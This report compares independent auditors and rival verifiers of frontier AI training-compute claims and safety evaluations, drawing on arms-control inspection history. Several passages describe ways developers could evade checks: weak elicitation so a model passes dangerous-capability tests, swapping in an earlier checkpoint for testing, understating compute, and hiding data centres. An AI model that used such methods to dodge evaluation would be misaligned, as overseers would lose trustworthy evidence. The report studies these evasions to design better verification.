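# Who should verify frontier AI training runs and safety evaluations: independent auditors or rivals?

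## What is being verified, and who could do the verifying?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, make claims about them that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how much computing went into a model, what it could do if misused, and which safeguards surround it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim of this sort is true. Independent auditors could do this, as could a developer's rivals, meaning competing companies or governments that stand to gain if the claim turns out to be false. Both kinds of inspector have a long record in arms control, but their record in AI is only beginning.

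Suppose the leading developers have agreed to spend no more than 10²⁶ operations on training any one model. One of them releases a new model and announces that training took 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that the model passed its safety tests. A competitor suspects that the company left part of the training out of its total and that the testers did not try hard to elicit dangerous behavior. A regulator now has to decide whom to believe. Compute limits of this kind remain proposals. In November 2026, Lifland (2026) was still arguing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* for a preliminary step, in which companies would report how they use their computing power and third-party auditors would check the reports.

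In this dispute, the developer is the host, the party whose conduct or claims the verifier checks. The verifier gathers and judges the evidence. The regulator is the audience, which must decide whether to believe the verifier's report. In other cases, the audience might be the public or another state. A verifier can be fully satisfied with the evidence and still achieve nothing if the people who must act on its report see good reason to distrust it.

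A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, or 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Twenty more days would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶ and put the host in breach. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so hosts guard them closely.

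A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions given to the model, the software around it and the amount of text it may process. Such differences can arise without cheating. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is a pass, so a host that wants to pass can do so by putting less effort into elicitation.

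### The claims inside a claim

The host's two statements contain at least five claims, and evidence that settles one may not help settle another.

Verifying how much compute a developer used is partly a matter of checking physical traces, because computing on this scale requires chips, buildings and electricity. A claim to have used no more than a certain amount is harder to check, because it is partly a claim that no other computing happened elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the verifier both to confirm that the declared computing went as the host described and to rule out undeclared computing, either in known data centres with unexplained hours or in data centres that nobody has disclosed. The parties must also agree on which computing counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher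 and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training, the large initial run, and warns that agreements may later have to cover post-training (further tuning of the model) or inference (the everyday running of it).

In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Extraction here usually means distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. To settle that accusation, a verifier would have to examine the training data and procedure, because a host could report its FLOP total honestly and still have taken its training material from a competitor's product.

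Scher and Thiergart list confirming which model was tested among the main difficulties in checking evaluations. A host could hand over an early checkpoint and release a later, more capable one. They suggest checking that the code and weights being tested are the same as those used in training or deployment. The regulator needs the same check for the compute claim, to know that the model trained with 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations is the one that was tested.

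In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models about two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, it performed like one about eight months old. CAISI also re-ran one of the science tests that DeepSeek had reported and got the same result, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the choice of tests and could have arisen without anyone inventing a number. A verifier can therefore confirm every score in a developer's report and still reject its conclusion. Scores may also not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test.

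*Whether safeguards are in force.* Developers use filters and refusals to stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Testers who want to measure the model's full ability ask for these safeguards to be turned off, so their results show little about whether the safeguards work or whether customers get them. A finding that safeguards are in force also goes out of date fastest, because a developer can change a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

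Confirming all five would still leave open the policy question of where to set the thresholds. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model took fewer than X operations to train and scored below Y on a risk evaluation does not show that X and Y were sensible choices.

### Who might check

A developer knows the most about its own model but is the wrong party to vouch for it. Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams inside companies are pressured to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Competitors also have a reason to want an outside check. On the page for a 2020 report about verifiable claims, OpenAI asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practice instead of cutting corners to gain an advantage.

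Some outside checking already happens. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations may see checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, and OpenAI plans more "embedded engagements", in which evaluators work inside the company. Commercial auditing may also grow soon. Six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration in September 2026 and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. No international agency inspects AI developers. Scher and Thiergart imagine international inspectors who would visit data centres and count chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory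 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model.

A third-party verifier has no declared stake in whether the host passes; in arms control, such an inspector is called impartial. A rival verifier is a competing developer or government that gains if the host turns out to be in breach.

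| Verifier | Example | Stake in the verdict | What it can usually see | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | METR, Transluce | None declared, though it needs the host's goodwill to get in | Whatever the host grants; at best checkpoints, code and staff | Third party |
| Commercial auditor | The auditors that the accord's signatories agreed to hire | None declared, though the host is often the paying client | Whatever the contract allows | Third party |
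| Host's own government | CAISI testing an American model | Public safety, and perhaps the success of national industry | Early access by agreement, or more if the law compels it | Third party |
| Rival developer | Another frontier company | Gains customers or time if the host has to stop | The public product or published weights, unless the companies strike a deal | Rival |
| Rival government | CAISI testing a Chinese model | Gains if the host's country looks weak or dishonest | Published weights and its own intelligence; inspection only by treaty | Rival |
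| International agency | None yet for AI | None of its own, though its member states have plenty | Whatever the agreement gives it | Third party |

CAISI is in the table twice, though its staff and methods may be the same in both cases, because "third party" and "rival" describe how a verifier relates to a particular host. One institute can therefore be both at the same time. For an American company, CAISI is an outside body that tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that such testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found safety problems, which the developers then dealt with. For a Chinese company, CAISI is part of a government that competes with China's.

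Evaluators may work with or without a developer's help, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) involved both. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, so UK AISI and CAISI could test it without Moonshot's help. They compared it with leading American models whose weights are secret. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes ran those American models with system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them on. An outsider ordinarily needs the developer's help to run a model that way.

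Audiences notice that a government institute's interests differ between foreign and domestic companies. When CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind and described a widening gap between the United States and China, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted its finding with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. With a domestic company, the natural worry is that a government will go easy on an industry it wants to win. A government institute's distance from politics can also change. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISI, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

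A foreign verifier is not necessarily a rival, either. UK AISI is foreign to every American developer it tests, but Britain has no obvious reason to want those developers to fail, so it makes sense to count the institute as a third party. A verifier that both the United States and China would accept would be much harder to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says there is interest in building checks into computing hardware partly because it is difficult to find a third party that everyone trusts.

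The word "adversarial" causes some confusion here because AI researchers already use it for a method of testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, defines adversarial testing as involving "structured attempts to circumvent model safeguards and elicit harmful behaviors" by the techniques a malicious user might try. Adversarial verification means verification by a party that gains if the host fails, whatever methods it uses. A non-profit with no stake in the result may spend weeks on adversarial testing, and a rival government may carry out adversarial verification just by reading the host's published documents and comparing them with its own satellite pictures.

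### Three ways to fail

Verification can fail in three ways. The verifier may miss a breach, reporting that it found none when the host broke the rule. A dangerous model may then reach the public with an endorsement, and competitors who kept to the limit fall behind the one who exceeded it. The verifier may also falsely accuse an honest host, which then loses months or its reputation and, if it is a state, may walk out of the agreement. Finally, the check itself may leak the host's confidential information.

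A verifier with imperfect measurements can usually reduce one of the first two errors only by accepting more of the other. Suppose its compute estimates can be off by 20 per cent either way, and its estimate for the host happens to match the true figure of 8.6 × 10²⁵. The range around that estimate still reaches 1.03 × 10²⁶, which is above the limit. If the verifier reports a breach whenever the range crosses the limit, it will accuse this honest host. If it reports a breach only when the whole range is above the limit, it will pass a host that used 1.2 × 10²⁶, because the range for that host starts at 0.96 × 10²⁶.

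Better measurements would shrink the range, but they generally require more access to the host's machines, records and staff, which raises the risk of a leak. The UN board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and observes that even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of a data centre, can reveal strategically sensitive information. Leaked weights are the worst case because nobody can make a rival give back a model it has copied, whereas a verifier can withdraw a false accusation and may catch a missed breach the following year.

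## What does arms control show about impartial and rival inspectors?

Diplomats have argued since 1946 over whether arms inspectors should come from a neutral body or from the other side. That year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would own all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and inspect every atomic facility without limit. Soviet leaders rejected the plan. According to the Arms Control Association, they soon began to argue that inspectors could monitor disarmament but not armament. In 1972, when the two countries first limited their long-range missiles, the Soviet Union still refused inspectors for fear of espionage, so each side had to watch the other by satellite.

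Writers on arms control saw merits in both kinds of inspector. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, thought a reciprocal system, in which each camp inspects the other, was easier to set up than a multilateral one. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, paid more attention to the countries that a reciprocal system leaves out. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near South Africa that may have been a nuclear test. A panel of American experts thought it probably was not, while a US Navy laboratory thought it was. The US government kept the data secret, so South Africa's neighbours, who had the most reason to worry, could not do their own analysis. Krass points out in the chapter *Technology and politics* that an internationally controlled satellite would have let every state draw its own conclusion.

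Krass also thought that an impartial body could discourage false accusations. Under a two-party treaty, a state that refuses an inspection looks guilty, even if it is protecting a legitimate secret or believes that the other side only wants to harass it. An impartial commission could examine the evidence first and reject weak requests. But he doubted that any such body could stay out of politics entirely, because someone has to decide where to point the cameras.

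Most of the practical experience has come since Krass wrote.

| Arrangement | Who inspected | What they could see | What they caught or missed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet, later Russian, officials | Declared missile sites and the gates of a factory in each country | Inspectors found no serious breach; US intelligence later reported a banned missile | Inspections stopped in 2001; the US withdrew in 2019 |
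| New START (2010) | American and Russian officials | Declared bases, and the number of warheads on a chosen missile | Neither side alleged a serious secret breach | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |
| IAEA safeguards (1970s onwards) | International staff | Declared nuclear material; more in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Caught a false declaration by North Korea; missed secret plants in several states | Continues |
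| UNSCOM in Iraq (1991) | Experts working for the UN, many on loan from governments | Almost anything in Iraq | Exposed a biological weapons programme | Left in 1998; the UN replaced it in 1999 |
| ABACC (1991) | Brazilians in Argentina and Argentines in Brazil, with the IAEA also checking | Declared nuclear material in both countries | No known diversion | Continues |
| OPCW (1997) | International staff | Declared chemical stocks and plants; any other site on challenge | Confirmed the destruction of declared stocks; Syria's declaration had gaps | Continues |

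### Rivals inspecting each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban makes checking easier, because a single banned missile anywhere is a breach. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk was still building a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American monitors live beside the plant. Soviet monitors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, in Utah.

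*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how a rival's monitors checked factories from the outside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few agreed gates, with advance notice. Monitors at the gates looked at the load, measured it and, when necessary, X-rayed it. Fence sensors or cameras covered the rest of the perimeter. The rival could therefore find out whether banned missiles were leaving the factory while learning little about how the factory worked. The negotiators of New START later dropped resident monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

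New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Twice a year the two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and warheads, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which made it hard to pass one off as another. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The host then opened the missile's nose, with a soft cover over the warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

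A few visits of this kind can be effective because the host does not know which missile the inspectors will choose. Suppose a host has put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles. One random choice has a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach. Ten choices find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and thirty choices over three years raise that to 96 per cent. However, the calculation covers only the missiles on the host's list. If the extra warheads are on a missile at a secret base, the inspectors have no chance of finding them, no matter how many of these visits they make.

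Each side searched for secret bases with spies and with satellites, radar and other instruments that it operated itself, which treaties call "national technical means". The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, then dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation. Krass thinks Soviet officials had probably realised how useful their own satellites would be. Later treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, though none of the agreements he examined defined the term.

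The same measurements can serve both verification and military intelligence. Missiles radio data to the ground during test flights, and Krass explains that a rival who intercepts the data can work out how much weight the missile can carry, which a treaty may limit. The rival can also estimate the missile's accuracy, which no treaty limited but military planners wanted to know. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting these signals. The SALT II Treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and the two governments later disagreed over what counted as impeding it.

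The two countries had set up a Standing Consultative Commission in the 1970s to handle disputes of this kind. Its members discussed suspicious activities in confidence and tried to find an explanation or a change of practice that would keep the agreement alive. Krass thought the commission was perhaps the most creative product of those negotiations. It let a rival verifier raise a doubt without publicly accusing the host, and it resolved many disputes before relations worsened in the 1980s.

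Across the INF Treaty, the 1991 START treaty and New START, Baker finds only one allegation of an attempt at serious, secret cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. American inspectors had not visited a Russian INF site since 2001, so the accusation rested on intelligence. Russia denied it, and the United States kept much of its evidence secret. NATO's members did not jointly endorse the finding until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following year. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by national technical means, was adequate, though he finds the timing of the accusation ambiguous.

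That is a good record, but neither country seems to have attempted the worst possible violation, which would have been to keep far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. Baker therefore calls the systems untested against such a violation, but also counts the lack of known attempts as some evidence that both governments expected to be caught.

The inspections depended on tolerable relations between the two governments. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, complaining that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same,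 but inspections did not restart. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, which also ended its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites.

### International inspectors and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its work resembles an audit, in that each country declares its nuclear material and inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, and install cameras and seals. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, which is often enough in principle to notice a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. For the most sensitive material, it checks enough randomly chosen containers to have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

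According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the full version of these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Krass pointed out in 1985 that inspectors had no authority to visit an undeclared site even if they suspected one existed, so a state could make a weapon in secret while appearing to comply fully. He quoted a former IAEA inspector who said the job required him to "ignore the many signs that may indicate the presence of clandestine activities" next door.

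Iraq then did more or less what Krass had described. Part of its secret weapons programme was in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency found out only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, by which time the country had come close to making a weapon. The inspectors' impartiality had little to do with this failure. The governments that wrote the rules in the early 1970s had limited inspections to declared material, partly because they would not accept wider access and partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, which those agencies failed to do in Iraq.

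Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit a much wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, inspectors may also wipe surfaces anywhere in the country to check for unexplained nuclear particles. In Iran, such samples revealed processed uranium at three suspected sites. But some states still have not accepted the Protocol. The IAEA does not automatically report that it found no breach. For 2021, it was still investigating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement in force.

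Even with these powers, the IAEA needs help finding suspect sites. Baker concludes that it identifies them mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that nothing else could replace these tips. The agencies also need the IAEA. Their methods are secret and their governments have obvious interests, so other countries may not believe their accusations alone, but samples taken by international inspectors might persuade them. In practice, then, rivals have done much of the searching for an impartial inspectorate.

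Inspected countries can come to see an impartial inspector as a tool of their enemies. In June 2025, the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of providing a pretext for the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with it.

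The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, has a power that the IAEA lacked in Iraq. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Krass had put the prospects for such an arrangement at "virtually nil", so he was wrong about what governments would sign. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, which is a version of the screening he recommended.

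He was closer to the truth about what governments would use. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one must reveal some of what it knows, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and may cover sensitive equipment in the meantime. Members did not use the power even against Syria, whose 2013 declaration had gaps that OPCW staff spent years trying to close. The OPCW has done much better with declared weapons, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all those stockpiles, some 72,000 tonnes.

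### Spying through a UN inspectorate

Inspectors usually work under rules that protect the host. *On-Site Inspections* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that agreements prescribe what inspectors may do in each type of inspection and give the host a say in who may serve as an inspector. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), no agreement allows "fishing expeditions", and whoever requests an inspection must show some connection with the items the treaty covers.

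The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked under very different rules. The Security Council created it in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and required Iraq, which had just lost a war, to let its inspectors go anywhere. With this access, the commission supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks and worked out that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

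But UNSCOM had no intelligence service and borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments, especially the United States. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work in Iraq as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN rather than their home governments, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

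The spying exposed Iraq's secrets and gave its government, which had certainly lied, a true complaint about the inspectors, and for nearly four years no inspectors were in the country to check what weapons it still had. After invading in 2003, the United States sent its own investigators, who concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

The IAEA's record on secrets looks much better. In a 1998 history that Baker quotes, the agency said that nobody had substantiated any unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. The IAEA is not a neutral source, but hosts would have had good reason to complain about any leaks. It also inspected under agreements that the hosts had negotiated and accepted, and it had little reason to collect military communications.

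### Brazil and Argentina

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina both had nuclear plants outside full international safeguards, and each had some reason to suspect the other. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to check nuclear material at Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to do the same in Brazil. Under a four-party agreement, the IAEA also inspects and must reach its own conclusions, though the two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment.

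Brazil and Argentina can thus each check the other's plants, and other countries, which might suspect the two of agreeing to overlook violations, can rely on the IAEA. Secrecy can still cause disputes. In 2004 Brazil kept the IAEA from seeing its uranium centrifuges, saying it had to protect its technology, and the two had to negotiate how much of the equipment inspectors could view. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the Additional Protocol.

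ABACC has reported no diversion in more than three decades, but both governments had largely given up the idea of a bomb before they created the agency. Krass suspected that on-site inspection becomes less necessary as it becomes more feasible, because a government has to trust its rival a good deal before letting the rival's inspectors in. This also makes it hard to compare the two kinds of inspector. Rivals inspected each other where two well-armed states had already decided to limit known weapons, while international inspectors also had to deal with Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The IAEA may have missed more than the American and Russian inspectors did more because of the states it inspected than because of its inspectors.

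### From missiles to training runs

Some of these methods would work on AI hardware. The chips that train frontier models come from a few manufacturers, so a verifier could number and count them much as New START's inspectors counted missiles. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records and financial transactions among the ways a state could look for undeclared data centres without the host's consent. They also suggest ways a host might respond, such as building underground, putting the data centre inside a power plant or using older chips.

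Baseline declarations would also help, even if the host lies in them. Baker points out that to prove a national total false, a rival needs to know about most of the country's sites, but if the country declares a number for each site, one visit may be enough. Detailed lies are also harder to keep consistent. When Syria was suspected of having built a secret reactor, it said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. An AI developer that understated its computing would have to make its chip purchases, electricity bills and maintenance records agree with the false figure.

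Governments might also accept inspectors in order to get chips. Krass argues that states agreed to IAEA safeguards largely in exchange for American nuclear technology, and that a chemical weapons treaty could not offer a similar incentive because no single supplier controlled the chemicals. Advanced AI chips seem closer to the nuclear case. A country that needs to import them might accept inspections to secure a reliable supply, but one that can make its own would not need to.

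Random visits work less well for checking how chips have been used. A missile banned by the INF Treaty was illegal wherever an inspector found it, but a chip looks the same whether it has just been used for a prohibited training run or for answering customers' questions. Inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, and swabs can pick up traces of it long after it has gone. Computing leaves traces only in records and stored files, which the host controls unless the chips or other equipment keep logs that the host cannot alter.

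Timing is a further problem. In the previous section's example, training took 100 days. A single inspection on a random day of the year would have only about a 27 per cent chance of falling within such a run. Inspections every three months would always catch it in progress, but in the worst case not until day 91. A nuclear inspector who discovers a diversion that late can still help, because the plutonium might still be found and the host may need more time to turn it into a bomb. By then, an AI developer may already have copied its latest checkpoint to another country. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

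Private companies also own most of the relevant secrets. The weapons under New START belonged to the two governments that signed it, but an AI treaty would bind governments to open the premises of companies that compete with one another and may not want the treaty. A similar problem arose in the 1980s, when an American proposal for inspections on demand covered only government-owned chemical plants and, later, government contractors, which left out most Western chemical companies. American officials justified the gap by citing the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Krass thought that lawyers could find ways around that problem if their government wanted inspections, but that a reluctant government could find plenty of legal obstacles.

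Commercial worries were easier to address in the nuclear industry. States without nuclear weapons feared that IAEA inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, so the states with nuclear weapons volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspection. A country that hosts leading AI developers could make a similar offer to countries whose developers are behind. This would reassure those countries that they were not the only ones being inspected, but it would not stop an inspector from learning something a competitor would pay for.

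Finally, a treaty limit on computing may become outdated. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations will become less meaningful because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, without a new training run. The rules would therefore need frequent revision, and inspection agreements have been slow to change. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and many states took far longer to accept it.

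### Baker's case for optimism

Baker is nevertheless cautiously hopeful in the 2023 study, most of which he wrote as a contractor for OpenAI. He considers only large-scale training on specialised chips with built-in mechanisms, such as tamper-evident logs, to show whether the host has followed the rules. He then asks which objections governments raised in nuclear negotiations and whether each would be harder to answer for AI.

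On secrecy, Baker notes that nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Both then let the other's inspectors stand close to their missiles. Disclosing the address of a data centre seems no worse. On cost, he roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres, including interruptions to their work, would cost less than or about as much as states have accepted for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is small next to what the largest AI companies spend on data centres. On political and legal resistance, he observes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors count medium-range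 missiles before long-range ones.

His optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are working on. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly after a failure or a change of political mood. The IAEA shows why the second matters. After 1991 it could quickly begin using powers already in its agreements, such as taking environmental samples, but new powers needed each state's consent and arrived years later.

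Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system faced one at least as great, was adopted and worked. A weakness of this argument is that different systems managed different difficulties. Two superpowers with small numbers of inspectors dealt with the secrecy of missile bases, while the IAEA dealt with large numbers of civilian plants whose secrets were less dangerous. An AI agreement might have to protect secrets as valuable as those at a missile base, inspect commercial facilities that change constantly, and do both within the length of a training run. The nuclear cases do not show that one system can do all of this at once. Baker also expects governments to be less willing to tolerate costly verification for AI, at least until they take its risks more seriously.

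Daley objects that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better analysis helps a verifier notice an undeclared run, but also lets it extract more secrets from the same data, such as how often a developer runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The host fears this and shares less. The verifier is then less certain, and opponents of the agreement at home can demand more intrusive checks, which alarm the host further.

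Krass treats the test-ban negotiations of 1963 as a warning. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. He argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. His calculations suggest that neither would have resolved much of that uncertainty. Even with good instruments, inspectors looking for a small underground explosion would have had to search about 100 square kilometres for evidence that might lie under 0.4 square kilometres. A single borehole would have had about one chance in 250 of finding it, and inspectors would have needed some 125 for an even chance. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, said ten years later that once he had seen what his own experts required, he was satisfied that Moscow would never have agreed to it. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake if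 they bargained over the number of visits to data centres before anyone had established what a visit could prove.

Daley proposes that the prospective parties test their methods together before their positions become fixed, measuring both what a method detects and what information it leaks. Seismologists did something similar through an international Group of Scientific Experts, whose work later contributed to the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

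Neither better chips nor joint tests would give a leading country a reason to sign an agreement. The American and Soviet treaties worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. Daley points out that AI may offer no such balance if the leading country expects its lead to become permanent. Even an agreement that only gave each side warning of the other's largest training runs would reduce that country's advantage, whoever the inspectors were.

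## How do a verifier's interests change what its report is worth?

How much an audience should learn from a verifier's report depends on how many times more likely the verifier was to make that report if it is true than if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio. An auditor that passes every host has a ratio of one, so the audience learns nothing from its clean reports (statements that it found no breach), even if most of them are true. The same is true of accusations from a rival that accuses everyone.

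Most verifiers fall somewhere between these extremes, and their interests affect where. In an example with invented figures, a regulator thinks before any inspection that there is a 20 per cent chance that a host has exceeded the compute limit. One possible verifier is an auditor who depends on the host for future work and gives it the benefit of the doubt. This auditor accuses the host in 70 per cent of breaches and 5 per cent of clean cases. The other is a rival who treats every odd-looking record as a sign of guilt, and who accuses the host in 95 per cent of breaches and 30 per cent of clean cases. The table applies these rates to 1,000 such hosts, of which 200 are in breach.

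| | Dependent auditor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations against the 200 hosts in breach | 140 | 190 |
| Accusations against the 800 clean hosts | 40 | 240 |
| Chance of breach after an accusation | 140 of 180, about 78% | 190 of 430, about 44% |
| Clean reports on the 200 hosts in breach | 60 | 10 |
| Clean reports on the 800 clean hosts | 760 | 560 |
| Chance of breach after a clean report | 60 of 820, about 7% | 10 of 570, about 2% |

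A verifier's report is most believable when it goes against the verifier's own interest. The auditor risks losing a client by accusing the host, so if it does accuse the host, a breach is very likely. The rival gives up an advantage by clearing the host, so its clean report is stronger evidence than the auditor's. If the rival accuses the host, the probability of a breach more than doubles, which gives the regulator good reason to look further, but the host is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

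The likelihood ratios show the same pattern. The auditor is 14 times as likely to accuse a guilty host as an innocent one (70 divided by 5), while the rival is only about three times as likely (95 divided by 30). The rival is 14 times as likely to clear an innocent host as a guilty one, and the auditor about three times. The ratios match because the example makes the two biases equal and opposite. Political scientists have long studied biased advisers too, and Calvert (1985) presented a rational-choice model of political advice in *The value of biased information*.

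### The assumptions behind the example

The example assumes that the two verifiers see equally good evidence and differ only in how they read it. A rival developer often sees only the public product. Suppose it therefore accuses the host in only 60 per cent of breaches, while still accusing 30 per cent of clean hosts. It now clears 80 guilty hosts and 560 innocent ones, so its clean report leaves a 12.5 per cent chance of breach, higher than the auditor's 7 per cent. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a similar trade-off, in which a leader chooses between an adviser with similar views but imprecise information and a more biased adviser who knows more. An auditor inside an AI company might have both less bias and better information than a rival.

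A rival's clean report is also better evidence of compliance than its silence, because a silent rival may never have looked, or may be protecting the source of what it knows. If the rival in the table investigates only half the time and otherwise keeps quiet, its silence leaves about a 13 per cent chance of breach, compared with 2 per cent after a clean report. Governments have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, but that doesn't mean they have no suspicions. To get the benefit of a rival's clean report, a regulator would need the rival to commit in advance to investigate and to publish what it finds.

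The rival's interests must also be opposed to the host's. A competitor that has exceeded the same limit may not want anyone to look closely at how developers count compute. Two leading companies might each overlook the other's breaches to stay ahead of everyone else. Their clean reports on each other would then be worth very little, although outsiders would take them for statements against interest.

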